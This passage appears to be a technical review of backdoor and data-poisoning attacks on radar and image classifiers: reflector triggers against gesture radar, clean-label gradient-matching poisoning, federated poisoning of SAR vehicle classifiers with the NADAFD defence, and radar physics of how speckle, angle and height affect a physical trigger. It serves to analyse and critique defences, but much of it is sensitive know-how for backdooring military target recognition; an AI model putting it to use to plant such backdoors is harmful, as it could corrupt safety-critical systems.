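In one experiment, with push as the true movement and pull as the target, the full method succeeded in 84% of cases. Moving the reflector to a less favourable part of the body reduced this to 66%, poisoning the first eight frames instead of the most important ones reduced it to 57%, and doing both reduced it to 48%. The reflector's echo therefore mattered, since traces of the room alone would not depend on where the person wore the reflector. The attack still succeeded in 82% of cases when the reflector was worn under clothing. A plate two inches square did about as well as one four inches square.

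Bi and colleagues also tested positions between those in the training data. The attack succeeded every time at all seven angles, four of them new to the network, but failed in a few cases when the distance changed. These tests used only the best of the trained networks, so the results can't be compared with the averages above. The angles describe where the person stood relative to the radar's central line. No experiment varied the direction the person faced, the closest equivalent of a vehicle's azimuth angle.

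### From a hallway to an airborne radar

No study has reported a physical trial of this kind against SAR, so anything that carries over has to do so by argument.

| | Hand-movement radar | SAR vehicle recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.8 to 2 m | Usually kilometres |
| Wavelength | About 4 mm | About 3 cm in MSTAR |
| Resolution | A few centimetres | About 30 cm in MSTAR |
| Target | A moving person | Usually a parked vehicle |
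| Input | 32 frames | One image |
| Control of the scene | The attacker performs the movement | The radar operator chooses the flight path |

Changes in distance matter less for airborne SAR than they did in the tests in the table. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so a reflector at 2 metres returns about 1/39 of the power it returns at 0.8 metres. Bi and colleagues suspect that this variation caused their few failures. For an aircraft five kilometres away, moving another 100 metres farther lowers the power by only about 8%. A SAR trigger also has to stand out only from the other echoes in its resolution cell, which weaken with distance in the same way.

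Resolution is a more serious obstacle. With 86 antennas, the indoor radar can separate objects about 1.3° apart, or roughly four centimetres at 1.6 metres. Its range resolution could reach three centimetres if it used its whole frequency band. The larger plate can therefore extend over several cells. In an MSTAR image, it would cover a ninth of one cell. Commercial X-band satellites typically resolve 0.25 to 1.4 metres, according to *SynSAR* (2026). At these resolutions, a SAR classifier could detect the plate only by the brightness of a spot.

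That spot would also be fainter. A flat plate's maximum radar cross-section, seen from far away, is 4π*A*²/*λ*², where *A* is the plate's area and *λ* is the radar's wavelength. The same plate's maximum cross-section is therefore about 1/67 as large at MSTAR's wavelength as at the indoor radar's. The finding that plate size hardly mattered can't be used to predict what a SAR classifier would detect.

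The person's movement helps the indoor attack because the software can remove the stationary background and keep the body with its reflector. A parked vehicle is as still as the ground around it, so the SAR chip also contains ground clutter and echoes from the vehicle's own metal corners. The ground can also change the reflector's echo. Doerry (2008), in *Reflectors for SAR Performance Testing*, considers a corner reflector one metre above perfectly reflecting ground, viewed at about 30° with a wavelength of 18 millimetres. Changing the viewing angle by 0.3° is enough to switch the ground's contribution from strengthening the echo to weakening it. At a slightly steeper angle, the strengthened echo has about twice the power of the weakened one.

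A time series also gives the attacker more chances. The person wears the reflector throughout the movement, so the network sees it in up to 32 frames, and the attack can still work if the echo is weak in some of them. A SAR classifier usually gets one image, so the attacker can't choose among frames, a choice that made a difference of 27 percentage points for Bi and colleagues. The attacker can still choose where to place the reflector, which made a difference of 18 points, but a well-placed reflector can end up facing away from the radar when the vehicle turns.

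The indoor attacker also chooses when to move and where to stand, and can record poisoned samples with an off-the-shelf radar board. An attacker who wanted to record poisoned SAR samples would need a radar aircraft or satellite, or would have to alter the scene while someone else collected the data. A data supplier with its own SAR is the attacker most likely to have the equipment already.

The finding most likely to transfer is that a network can learn a real reflector's echo, with its natural variation, from very few recordings. Twelve were enough for an average success rate above 80%, although Bi and colleagues reused the recorded frames in many training samples and tested mostly at the same 12 positions. Using simulation to compare positions and real measurements to supply the poison could also transfer, since a simulator too crude to generate poisoned data may still be good enough for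 the comparison.

### Clean-label triggers that never appear in training

Anyone with a video of the session can easily see that a push has been mislabelled "pull". *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, by Dao, Doan and Wong, from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, describes an attack that avoids both the wrong label and the visible trigger. They tested it on optical images of faces and animals, not on radar.

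In one experiment, the attacker wants a network to label a cat as a koala when a tennis ball is in the picture. The attacker has photographs of cats with tennis balls and can edit a few of the koala photographs in the training set. The attacker first calculates how training on the cat photographs, wrongly labelled "koala", would change the network's weights. Then the attacker adjusts the pixels of the real koala photographs until training on them changes the weights in nearly the same direction. The quantity to minimise is:

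*mismatch = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)*

*g₁* is the gradient, or direction of change, from the edited koalas, and *g₂* is the gradient from the mislabelled cats. The mismatch is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The edited photographs have the correct label and contain no tennis ball, and they look like koalas because no pixel changes by more than 16 levels out of 255. The trained network still responds to a real ball beside a real cat.

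The table gives attack success rates for networks that the victim had fine-tuned in every layer.

| Poisoned training images | Sunglasses | Tennis ball | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, trigger visible | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wrong labels, picture of the trigger pasted in | 17.3% | 26.6% | 1.2% |
| Wrong labels, photographs of the real trigger | 99.5% | 73.0% | 56.4% |
| Correct labels, trigger absent, pixels adjusted | 99.1% | 75.3% | 61.5% |

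The attack in the last row required only 27 to 30 edited images, or 0.23% to 0.29% of the training set, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Its rates are probably somewhat overestimated, because half of the trigger photographs used for scoring had also been used to adjust the pixels. Dao and colleagues tested only one pair of classes for each trigger. The small leads over the third row are within the variation between runs.

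For SAR, the second and third rows may be the most important. Pasting a picture of an object into training images worked poorly compared with using photographs of the object itself, although the images were mislabeled in both cases. An attacker who adds computed reflector echoes to training chips and later relies on a real reflector could face the same gap, with speckle and changes in viewing angle in place of lighting and pose.

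The first row resembles an attack by someone who can leave a reflector beside vehicles of one type during data collection but cannot edit the files. This approach failed almost completely here, but it worked for one pair of volunteers in the 2024 version of the study. Dao and colleagues reached a success rate of 81.5% for that pair by adding only correctly labelled photographs of the target person in sunglasses. The rate was already 26.2% without those photographs, perhaps because the target person's ordinary glasses resembled the trigger. A reflector that happened to resemble a bright feature of the target vehicle might also start with a higher success rate.

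The pixel adjustments also work mainly against the type of network used to compute them. When Dao and colleagues computed them on ResNet18, the attack succeeded in 81.5% of cases against ResNet18 and in at most 0.4% against three other types. Computing them on all four types together raised the rates to between 37.2% and 93.7%, so an attacker who can narrow the victim's network to a few likely types can compute the adjustments on all of them. Of 15 defences, two filters found some of the poisoned images but often discarded many clean ones, and a method that retrains the suspect network worked well.

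If the method worked on MSTAR, editing 10% of the T72 class would mean altering 23 chips, less than 1% of the training set. That would ease the shortage of chips that limits ordinary clean-label attacks. The adjusted pixels would not have to obey radar physics, because the attacker edits them after the radar has recorded the image. But the attacker would need SAR images of the other vehicle with the real reflector in place, or a simulation accurate enough to replace them.

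## Poisoned participants in shared training of a SAR classifier

Participants in federated learning train on their own private images, so a malicious one can plant a backdoor by altering its own chips. Hou and colleagues planted backdoors this way in SAR classifiers and proposed a defence called NADAFD ("noise-aware and dynamically adaptive federated defense"). They report that with NADAFD the attacks succeed on about 10% or less of triggered MSTAR chips, compared with 85% to 99% without a defence.

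### How one participant reaches everyone's model

Training proceeds in rounds. In each one, the server sends the current model to some of the participants and averages the changes to its weights that they send back. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, describe the basic method, federated averaging, which amounts to:

*new model = old model + η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K) ÷ K*

Here *Δ_i* is participant *i*'s change to the weights, *K* is the number of participants in the round, and *η* is a step size that the server chooses. Some versions give more weight to participants with more images, but a malicious participant can then gain influence by overstating how many images it has.

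Suppose five participants train in a round and one is malicious. The other four have no images with the trigger, so their training has little effect on the weights that detect it. If the attacker raises one of those weights by 1, the average rises by 0.2, and the server sends the result to everyone. Averaging dilutes the attack, but training on honest data does little to reverse it, so small changes can build up over many rounds. An attacker can also offset the dilution by scaling up its update before sending it.

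The number of poisoned updates matters more than who sends them. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested this in *SoK* with 875 training runs on ordinary images. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in all 30 settings they compared, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. But in one setting, a single attacker that sent poisoned updates four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers.

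### The attack on MSTAR

Hou and colleagues simulated ten participants, and the server chose five at random in each of 200 rounds. Their MSTAR training set has 2,814 chips, or about 281 per participant if divided evenly. Most of their tests divide the classes unevenly, so one participant may have many T72s and another almost none.

Each malicious participant adds a trigger, a bright 3-by-3-pixel "scatterer", to some of its chips and changes their labels to a fixed target label. If three attackers each alter 30% of their own chips (a local poisoning rate of 30%), about 9% of all training chips would carry the trigger.

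Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 88.5% of triggered chips at a local poisoning rate of 10%, 95.7% at 20% and 97.3% at 30%. In a separate test, a single attacker among the ten achieved a success rate of 85.2%.

These figures depend on how often the attackers take part. If the server picks them the same way it picks other participants, a lone attacker joins about 100 of the 200 rounds. But in the "persistent" attack, Hou and colleagues repeat the poisoning in every round, which could mean they force the attackers into every round. Lian and colleagues point out that the 2020 study Hou and colleagues cite for this attack did force attackers into every round.

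The "one-shot" attack poisons a single round and still succeeds on 95.6% of triggered MSTAR chips when the classes are unevenly divided. Hou and colleagues don't specify which round, or whether the attacker scales up its update. The round matters because a backdoor planted in round 20 would have to persist through 180 more rounds of training, while one planted in the last round has no time to fade.

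### Comparing updates with wavelets

NADAFD starts by looking for unusual changes to the weights. The server applies a Haar wavelet transform to each update, which replaces neighbouring numbers with their averages and differences, and repeats this on the averages to give three levels of detail. It then compares the participants at every position:

*E_i = |W(Δ_i)|²*

*D = largest E_i − smallest E_i*

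*M = 1 where D > ζ × mean(D), and 0 elsewhere*

*W* is the wavelet transform, *E_i* is the energy of participant *i*'s update at one position, and *ζ* sets the sensitivity. If five participants have energies of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 4.0, *D* is 3.1. With a mean *D* of 1 and a *ζ* of 2, the server marks that position as suspicious. The mask *M* doesn't identify the participant responsible, and an honest participant with images of unusual vehicles could produce the same gap.

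Hou and colleagues chose wavelets because they expect SAR triggers to lie in the low frequencies of an image. But they apply the transform to network weights, and the filters in a network layer have no natural order. Swapping two filters along with their connections changes the wavelet transform without changing any predictions. The server can still compare participants because they all start the round from the same model, but a low-frequency pattern in the image need not produce a low-frequency change in the weights.

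The next step needs a mask over the image, so Hou and colleagues apply the inverse wavelet transform to *M* and call the result *M_spatial*. That operation gives values for the weights, not for the pixels of a chip, and they don't explain how they match weights to pixels. They acknowledge that the mask indicates abnormal directions in the updates rather than the trigger's exact location.

### Training with noise and a known trigger

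The server then makes extra training images and sends them to the participants:

*x_adv = x · (1 + N) + ξ · T · M_spatial*

*total loss = loss on x + β × loss on x_adv*

*x* is a chip, and *N* is random noise from a Gamma distribution, a standard model of speckle. *T* is the trigger pattern, and *ξ* sets how strongly the server adds it. The loss measures the network's error, and *β* sets the weight given to the altered images. Hou and colleagues use 0.05 for *ξ* and 0.5 for *β*. Because Gamma noise is never negative, the formula as written brightens every pixel, whereas real speckle also darkens some.

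The altered images keep their correct labels, so if *T* is the attacker's trigger, honest participants train the network to ignore it. That would be a strong defense, but a real server never sees a poisoned chip and wouldn't know the trigger. The wavelet step could at best suggest where a trigger lies, and no step in the method reconstructs what it looks like.

Hou and colleagues use the same symbol, *T*, for the attacker's trigger when they define the attack. They may have used a general-purpose pattern instead, but they describe none. In their parameter tests, the attack success rate was about 15% with *ξ* at 0.02 or less and about 3% with *ξ* at 0.05. Since *ξ* affects only the part of the formula that contains *T*, the improvement came from adding the pattern more strongly. The low success rates may therefore apply only when the server already knows the trigger. Repeating the test with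 a *T* that differs from the attacker's trigger would show how much protection remains when the server has to guess.

### Reducing the weight of erratic participants

The last part of NADAFD scores each participant by how much its behaviour changes from one round to the next:

*H_i = γ × |Δ_i now − Δ_i in the previous round| + δ × D_KL(predictions now, predictions in the previous round)*

*weight_i ∝ exp(−H_i) if H_i < τ, and 0 otherwise*

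*D_KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions of participant *i*'s model have shifted, and *γ* and *δ* balance the two terms. Hou and colleagues call *H* a health score, although a high value is bad. If four participants score 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 and a fifth scores 2.0, the fifth receives about 6% of the total weight instead of an equal share of 20%.

Hou and colleagues set the cut-off *τ* at the 95th percentile of the scores. If the server computes *τ* from the five participants in a round, the highest scorer always reaches it, so the server excludes one participant every round, even when all five are honest, and never excludes more than one unless scores tie. Participants are also selected at random, so one chosen in a given round has only an even chance of having taken part in the round before. Hou and colleagues don't explain what the server compares when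 the earlier update is missing.

The score also measures only inconsistency, so an attacker who poisons the same share of the same chips in every round may look steadier than an honest participant with few images. In the one run that Hou and colleagues plot, however, the malicious participants stay clearly less healthy than the honest ones throughout training.

Comparing predictions requires images on the server. Hou and colleagues allow the server a small public or synthetic SAR dataset and argue that this doesn't compromise anyone's privacy. Dao and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the server has clean data in federated learning generally. Public data is easier to obtain for the MSTAR vehicles than for vehicles whose images no participant would release.

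### Results against other defences

The table gives attack success rates when the classes are unevenly divided. The MSTAR columns cover three local poisoning rates, and the last column covers the persistent attack on OpenSARShip, a set of satellite radar images of ships.

| Defence | MSTAR, 10% | MSTAR, 20% | MSTAR, 30% | OpenSARShip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (federated averaging) | 88.5% | 95.7% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
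| Krum | 42.1% | 55.7% | 63.0% | 74.0% |
| Median | 36.8% | 49.1% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
| FSBA | 21.2% | 31.4% | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| RRPD | 17.8% | 28.1% | 35.4% | 40.4% |
| EH-AT | 14.2% | 24.3% | 31.8% | 31.3% |
| FedID | 12.3% | 18.7% | 25.4% | 32.4% |
| Lockdown | 10.7% | 16.2% | 22.9% | 29.1% |
| NADAFD | 3.2% | 5.7% | 8.9% | 11.2% |

NADAFD also preserved clean accuracy best. At a local poisoning rate of 30% on MSTAR, it scored 88.9%, compared with 86.9% for Lockdown and 85.3% without a defence. When Hou and colleagues divided the MSTAR classes even more unevenly, the persistent attack's success rate rose to only 10.0% against NADAFD but reached 30.3% against Lockdown.

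The size of NADAFD's lead is uncertain because its reported figures disagree. In the parameter tests, the attack success rate with NADAFD is below 3% on both datasets. Other results for the same persistent attack and settings (30% of participants malicious, a 30% local poisoning rate and the same uneven division) give 9.3% on MSTAR and 11.2% on OpenSARShip. NADAFD would still be well ahead of Lockdown at the higher rates, but the threefold difference between two reports of the same experiment is larger than many of the gaps in the table.

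Hou and colleagues also don't report how often an unpoisoned model assigns triggered chips to the target label. A model with 95% clean accuracy would put about 0.6% of chips into each wrong class if its errors were evenly spread. The remaining 8.9% under NADAFD could come from a surviving backdoor or from errors that the bright patch causes by itself.

### What the rival defences were

Krum and Median, the two oldest defences in the table, rely on honest participants outnumbering malicious ones. Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours, and Median takes the middle value for each weight. Both work less well when honest updates differ widely, as they do when participants hold images of different vehicles.

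*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is the strongest competing defense. It lets each participant train only a quarter of the network's weights, chosen for their importance to that participant's data. After training, the server deletes any weight that too few participants kept. Weights that detect a trigger should matter only to the attackers, so this step removes most of them.

In their own test of Lockdown, Huang and colleagues used 40 participants, four of them malicious, and a photograph dataset with unevenly divided classes. When the attackers poisoned half of their images, Lockdown reduced the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 3.4%. Lockdown worked better when the attackers poisoned more of their images, because heavier poisoning pushed their choice of weights further from everyone else's. The attack succeeded 7.6% of the time at a local poisoning rate of 5% and 3.3% of the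 time at 80%. Hou and colleagues found the opposite on MSTAR, where the attack's success rate against Lockdown more than doubled as the local poisoning rate rose from 10% to 30%.

The reversal may be due to the radar images or to the set-up. Huang and colleagues deleted weights that fewer than 20 of their 40 participants had kept. Hou and colleagues had only ten participants, so the same threshold would delete every weight, but they don't report the one they used. Their participants also had less data for choosing important weights, with about 281 chips each compared with 1,250 photographs each in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Lockdown might do better on MSTAR after careful tuning.

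FSBA is harder to interpret because it is an attack, but Hou and colleagues describe it as a defence that looks for outlying updates. They cite a paper on poisoning attacks for it. Beside their results they cite a different paper, which introduced FSBA as an invisible backdoor attack using the frequency domain and singular value decomposition. Chen and Xu, who apparently also led the work on FSBA, had already built a related attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack Through Singular Value Decomposition* (2024). It splits an image into components ordered by importance and replaces the least important ones with those of a trigger image. This procedure does not identify updates for a server to reject.

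Hou and colleagues write that they "adapted" FSBA to federated SAR training, but they don't explain how. They may have turned its decomposition into a detector, or attached the wrong name and citation to some other method. Either way, readers cannot reproduce that row of the table. Unlike FSBA, EH-AT is a defence, but it comes from work on recognising radio signal types, so it also needed adapting. The citation for the OpenSARShip dataset leads to OpenSARUrban, a collection of city scenes.

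### Removing one part at a time

Hou and colleagues also tested NADAFD without each of its three parts. The table gives success rates for the persistent attack.

| Version | MSTAR, even classes | MSTAR, uneven classes | OpenSARShip, even classes | OpenSARShip, uneven classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.5% | 9.3% | 8.7% | 11.2% |
| No wavelet comparison | 12.8% | 25.3% | 18.1% | 33.2% |
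| No noise training | 13.0% | 16.4% | 18.3% | 22.2% |
| No health scores | 11.6% | 14.9% | 16.0% | 21.4% |

With uneven classes, the wavelet comparison is clearly the most important part of the defence. Removing it raises the attack's success rate on MSTAR from 9.27% to 25.27%, close to the 26.5% that the same attack achieves against Lockdown. Without any defence the rate is 98.3%, so the other two parts together still provide most of the protection.

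Hou and colleagues state that when the classes are even, too, removing the wavelet comparison does the most damage. But in their figures for the persistent attack, removing the noise training is very slightly worse on both datasets. The method's logic also suggests the opposite pattern, with the comparison most useful when the classes are even, because honest participants with similar data should send similar updates, which makes an attacker's update easier to spot.

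One possible reason is that taking out the wavelet step removes a detector and also changes the noise training, because the mask determines where the server adds *T* to the extra training images. Replacing the mask with a random one of the same size would separate the two effects.

### A small bright patch at low frequencies

Hou and colleagues describe the trigger both as a high-intensity patch of 3 by 3 pixels and as an imperceptible low-frequency change. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because low frequencies represent gradual changes in brightness and a patch three pixels wide has sharp edges. In a chip of 128 by 128 pixels, keeping only the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each axis would remove more than half of the patch's energy, roughly halve its peak brightness, and widen it to about eight pixels across.

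Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found that small patches add strong high-frequency content to photographs. A detector based on this content caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. When they removed the high frequencies from existing triggers, the success rate was unsatisfactory, so they had to design new, smooth triggers.

The trigger on MSTAR could therefore be a visible bright patch or a wide, faint smudge. The patch would be easier to detect in the image, and the smudge would look less like the echo of a small reflector. Hou and colleagues give no measure of how visible the trigger is. Their reason for expecting SAR triggers at low frequencies is weaker than it looks, because ordinary photographs also concentrate their energy there.

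### The speckle test

Hou and colleagues designed the NADAFD defence specifically for radar mainly because of speckle, which they argue hides triggers and makes honest participants' updates look suspicious. To test NADAFD under speckle, they added four levels of Gamma noise to the test chips and measured accuracy while attackers were poisoning the training. NADAFD had the best overall score on both datasets.

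The chips in this test had no trigger, so a high score shows only that the model still recognises vehicles in noisier images. That is useful, but the test does not measure whether the backdoor still works in those images. Noise could weaken the trigger and lower the attack success rate even if the defence had no effect. It could also hide the differences that the defence relies on. Adding the trigger to the same noisy chips and reporting the attack success rate at each noise level would have tested this with almost no extra work.

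### Attackers who know the defence

NADAFD adjusts its thresholds during training because, as Hou and colleagues argue, attackers can vary their triggers and poisoning strength from round to round. In the paper's experiments, however, attackers vary neither the trigger nor the strength. They poison either one round or every round, and none tries to keep its health score low or its update inside the normal range.

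Huang and colleagues did run such tests on Lockdown. In one, the attackers didn't update their choice of weights, although the method requires it, and the attack's success rate rose to 86.3% with uneven classes. Changing one setting reduced it to 4.6%. In another, the attackers knew which weights the server would keep and poisoned those. The success rate was again 86.3%, and Huang and colleagues found no remedy. They note, however, that such an attacker needs information participants wouldn't normally have.

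*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that attacks tailored to a defence have broken leading federated defences, and that few researchers have studied how to resist such attacks. NADAFD's 8.9% and Lockdown's 22.9% on MSTAR both come from tests against untailored attacks, so tailored attacks could change the ranking.

A mathematical analysis by Hou and colleagues doesn't fill this gap. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training converges to within a certain error. The trigger's contribution to that error is proportional to (1 − *κ*)², where *κ* is the share of the trigger's influence that the wavelet step suppresses. With a *κ* of 0.9, only 1% of the contribution remains. But the proof takes *κ* as given, and an attacker who knew the defence would try to make it small. Such an attacker could also learn from the server's extra training images, which go to every participant, including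 the malicious ones.

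## What speckle and viewing angle do to a trigger

Hou and colleagues used one fixed trigger pattern on every poisoned chip. A real object can't produce a constant pattern, because its echo mixes with the echoes around it and changes with the radar's direction. Few studies have had to face this problem because, according to the survey by Ruan and colleagues, existing attacks on SAR classifiers essentially alter only the two-dimensional image, after the radar has formed it. Standard radar formulas give a good estimate of how much a real trigger would vary.

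### The statistics of speckle

Radar engineers usually describe speckle in terms of intensity, which is the square of the echo's amplitude. On even ground, intensity follows a Gamma distribution, which *MuLoG, or How to apply Gaussian denoisers to multi-channel SAR speckle reduction?* (2017) gives as:

*p(I) = L^L · I^(L−1) · exp(−L·I/R) / (Γ(L) · R^L)*

*I* is the measured intensity, *R* is the average for that kind of ground, and Γ is the gamma function. *L* is the number of looks, which are independent measurements of the same patch that the processor averages. The standard deviation of the intensity is *R*/√*L*, which is 100% of the mean with one look and 50% with four.

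With one look, the formula reduces to an exponential distribution, as *Hypothesis Testing in Speckled Data with Stochastic Distances* (2012) also states. An MSTAR chip with its phase intact is a single-look image. On uniform ground, about 10% of its pixels would have less than a tenth of the average intensity, and about 2% would have more than four times the average.

The Gamma distribution fits radar returns from grass better than those from vehicles. *Regression Model for Speckled Data with Extremely Variability* (2024) notes that the distribution seldom fits when the resolution cell is small relative to the target, as in cities. A 30-centimetre cell on a tank may contain one dominant corner instead of many small reflectors. The calculations below therefore start with a trigger on open ground.

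### Adding an echo to clutter

A radar echo has an amplitude and a phase, so engineers write it as a complex number. Czikhardt, van der Marel and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Signal-to-Clutter Ratio of InSAR Corner Reflectors From SAR Time Series*, describe the value in each cell as the sum of the reflector's complex echo and those of its surroundings. Suppose the clutter has an average power of 1 and the trigger's echo has a power of *r*. The combined intensity is:

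*I = |√r + c|² = r + 2√r · Re(c) + |c|²*

Here *c* is the random clutter echo, and Re(*c*) is the part of it in step with the trigger's echo. Re(*c*) averages zero, so the mean intensity is 1 + *r*. The middle term has variance 2*r* and the last term has variance 1. They are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of the intensity is √(1 + 2*r*).

The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The amplitude column matters because many classifiers receive amplitude instead of intensity.

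| Trigger-to-clutter power, *r* | Variation in intensity | Variation in amplitude | Chance that the trigger darkens its pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clutter alone) | 100% | 52% | – |
| 1 | 87% | 47% | 24% |
| 10 | 42% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 14% | 7% | Practically none |

*Change detection in SAR time-series based on the coefficient of variation* (2019) likewise finds that the variation in amplitude depends only on how strongly the target stands out from the speckle, falling from 52% toward zero as the target gets stronger.

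Measurements support this model. Czikhardt and colleagues studied 48 corner reflectors at 24 sites in the Netherlands, using three years of Sentinel-1 satellite images taken every six days. The first year's images predate the reflectors. Before installation, the amplitudes in a sample cell followed a Rayleigh distribution, as expected for pure clutter. Afterwards, they followed a Rice distribution, as expected for a constant echo plus clutter.

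Pasting fixed values into a brightness image produces a trigger that never varies. The network can learn a narrow rule that depends on those exact values, and both the training and test chips will satisfy it. The intensity of a real trigger ten times as strong as the clutter would vary by 42% from one patch of ground to the next. A success rate measured with pasted pixels may therefore overstate how often a real object would work.

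Random noise can introduce the opposite error. Hou and colleagues' defence multiplies a whole chip by Gamma noise, which makes a strong reflector fluctuate by the same percentage as the grass. In real images, stronger reflectors fluctuate by a smaller percentage.

Averaging more looks would reduce speckle. In a simulation from *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality* (Doerry and Bickel, 2024), a point target in speckle became more obvious as the number of looks grew. However, a radar that divides one pass into several looks loses resolution, which the classifier needs to tell vehicles apart.

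Adding echoes as complex numbers removes one error but doesn't make a simulated object realistic. In *SATEN*, Doom, Szul and Borth (2023) added the expected echoes of whole vehicles to background echoes in this way. Networks trained on images of real vehicles did not classify the virtual ones accurately, and a network trained to tell real from virtual did so with more than 99.9% accuracy. One possible reason is that this method keeps echoes from ground that a real vehicle would shadow. A small trigger would leave fewer such echoes than a whole vehicle.

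### Interference with the vehicle

A reflector mounted on a vehicle as a trigger may share a resolution cell with one of the vehicle's scattering centres. Moving the reflector a quarter of a wavelength along the line of sight (7.8 millimetres at MSTAR's 9.6 GHz) reverses the phase of its echo, as it does on open ground.

Suppose the vehicle's echo in that cell has an amplitude of 1 and the reflector's has an amplitude of 0.8. If the echoes are in phase, their sum has an amplitude of 1.8. If they are exactly out of phase, the sum is 0.2, and attaching the reflector makes the vehicle's bright spot almost disappear. The power differs by a factor of 81 between the two cases.

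Turning the vehicle can switch the reflector from brightening the spot to cancelling it, even if the reflector stays in the same place on the vehicle. If the reflector sits 20 centimetres to one side of the scattering centre, as seen from the radar, a 2.2° turn changes the difference between their distances from the radar by the necessary 7.8 millimetres. MSTAR's images of each vehicle are about 1° apart, so the reflector could brighten the spot in one image and cancel it two or three images later.

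Changing the depression angle can also reverse the relative phase of the reflector and the scattering centre. If the reflector is 23 centimetres higher, this happens between 17° and 15°, the usual MSTAR training and test angles. A mounted trigger could therefore brighten a cell in a training chip and darken it in the test chip taken at the same heading.

The ground adds further echoes. Doerry and Bickel show a SAR image of a tank that appears to have three gun barrels. One is the direct echo, and the other two come from waves that bounced off the ground once or twice. Doerry expects the ground to affect a trihedral's echo more at angles shallower than about 35°, which include the angles usually used in MSTAR.

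### Reflectors that face the wrong way

A trihedral returns its strongest echo along its axis, which is about 35° from each plate. According to Doerry, a trihedral with triangular plates returns at least half its peak power over nearly 50° in azimuth and 40° in elevation. Square plates give a stronger echo but over a narrower range of angles.

If one plate lies level, the axis points about 35° above the horizon. Doerry's formula then gives these values at a depression angle of 17°:

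| Turned away from the radar in azimuth | Share of the trihedral's greatest power |
|---|---|
| 0° | 55% |
| 20° | 27% |
| 40° | Less than 2% |

A level trihedral fixed to a vehicle would therefore return at least half the power it returns when facing the radar over only 40° of heading, or a ninth of the full circle. Descriptions of a trihedral as bright over 60° or 90° use a looser threshold. *Radar cross section of triangular trihedral reflector with extended bottom plate* (Doerry and Brock, 2009) reports that conventional trihedrals return a substantially smaller echo when viewed from a shallow angle. Tilting them forward helps but causes other problems.

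A flat plate reflects strongly over a much narrower range of angles. Its echo follows the sinc function in the scattering model that Peng and colleagues use. At 9.6 GHz, the echo from a plate 30 centimetres wide loses half its power when the plate turns 1.3° from the radar's line of sight, and falls to zero at 3°. The plate's peak echo is three times as powerful as that of a triangular trihedral with edges of the same length, but the plate is bright over less than 1% of headings, and only if it also tilts upwards by the right amount.

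The vehicle can block even a reflector that faces the radar. At a depression angle of 17°, a vehicle 2.5 metres high hides a half-metre-high object on the ground up to 6.5 metres behind it. A trigger beside the hull would therefore disappear when the vehicle stood between it and the radar. The hull would not hide a reflector on the roof, though a turret might. However, the reflector's height would change where it appears in the image.

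### Height shifts the trigger in the image

A SAR image places each echo according to its distance from the radar. A point above the ground is closer to the radar than the ground directly below it, so it appears shifted towards the radar. In a slant-range image, where one axis is distance along the line of sight, the shift is:

*shift = height × sin(depression angle)*

For a point two metres high, the results are:

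| Depression angle | Shift | Resolution cells of 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.52 m | 1.7 |
| 17° | 0.58 m | 1.9 |
| 30° | 1.00 m | 3.3 |

The usual MSTAR test changes the depression angle from 17° to 15°. This moves the trigger by only 0.07 metres, less than a quarter of a resolution cell, so the test barely measures the effect. A change from 15° to 30° moves the trigger by 0.48 metres, almost three pixels at the pixel size Peng and colleagues use.

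Height also matters when the depression angle stays the same. The trigger always shifts towards the radar, so it appears farther forward when the vehicle faces the radar and farther back when it faces away. At 17°, the trigger moves 1.17 metres, or almost four cells, relative to the wheels or tracks between those two headings. An attacker who paints the trigger at one fixed point on the vehicle's ground plan would put it in the wrong place at most headings. The vehicle's roof parts shift in the same way, so the trigger would move less relative to them.

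A raised object can also look blurred. *Synthetic Aperture Radar Height of Focus*, by Doerry and Bickel, explains that SAR usually focuses on one surface, such as the ground, and tends to displace and smear objects above or below it. The radar's flight path can make this worse. For an object only two metres high, the displacement probably matters more than the smearing.

### Size, reliability and concealment

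A trigger can overcome speckle by being bright, and its brightness depends steeply on its size. For a trihedral with triangular plates, Doerry gives the greatest radar cross-section as:

*σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)*

Here *a* is the length of the edges where the plates meet, and *λ* is the wavelength. For square plates the formula is 12π*a*⁴/*λ*², which gives nine times the power for the same edge length. For the reflectors in the Dutch experiment, with edges of 0.9 metres and a wavelength of about 5.5 centimetres, the triangular formula gives about 890 square metres, which matches the 29.5 decibels that Czikhardt and colleagues list.

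At MSTAR's wavelength, the same formula gives 35 square metres for 30-centimetre edges and 2.2 square metres for 15-centimetre edges. If the larger reflector is 100 times as strong as the clutter, the smaller one is only about six times as strong, and the variation in intensity rises from 14% to 51%. A small dent or a slightly tilted plate would reduce the power further.

A larger reflector makes the trigger steadier. Lengthening its edges by 78% increases the reflected power tenfold, which reduces the variation from 42% to 14%. But the larger reflector is also easier to see, both on the ground and in the image.

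The Gamma distribution shows how easily a trigger could be hidden in an image. Suppose a chip of 128 by 128 pixels contains only even ground, with a mean clutter intensity of 1. A trigger with four times the clutter's power has a mean intensity of 5, and about 110 clutter pixels would be at least that bright. The trigger would blend in, but its intensity would vary by 60%. At ten times the clutter's power, the mean is 11, and only about one chip in four would contain a clutter pixel that bright. The trigger would then be conspicuous on open ground, and its intensity would still vary by 42%.

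A vehicle's bright spots could hide a stronger trigger, but a trigger placed among them would again be subject to the interference described above. Real ground also has stones, ruts and bushes, which produce more bright pixels than the Gamma distribution predicts.

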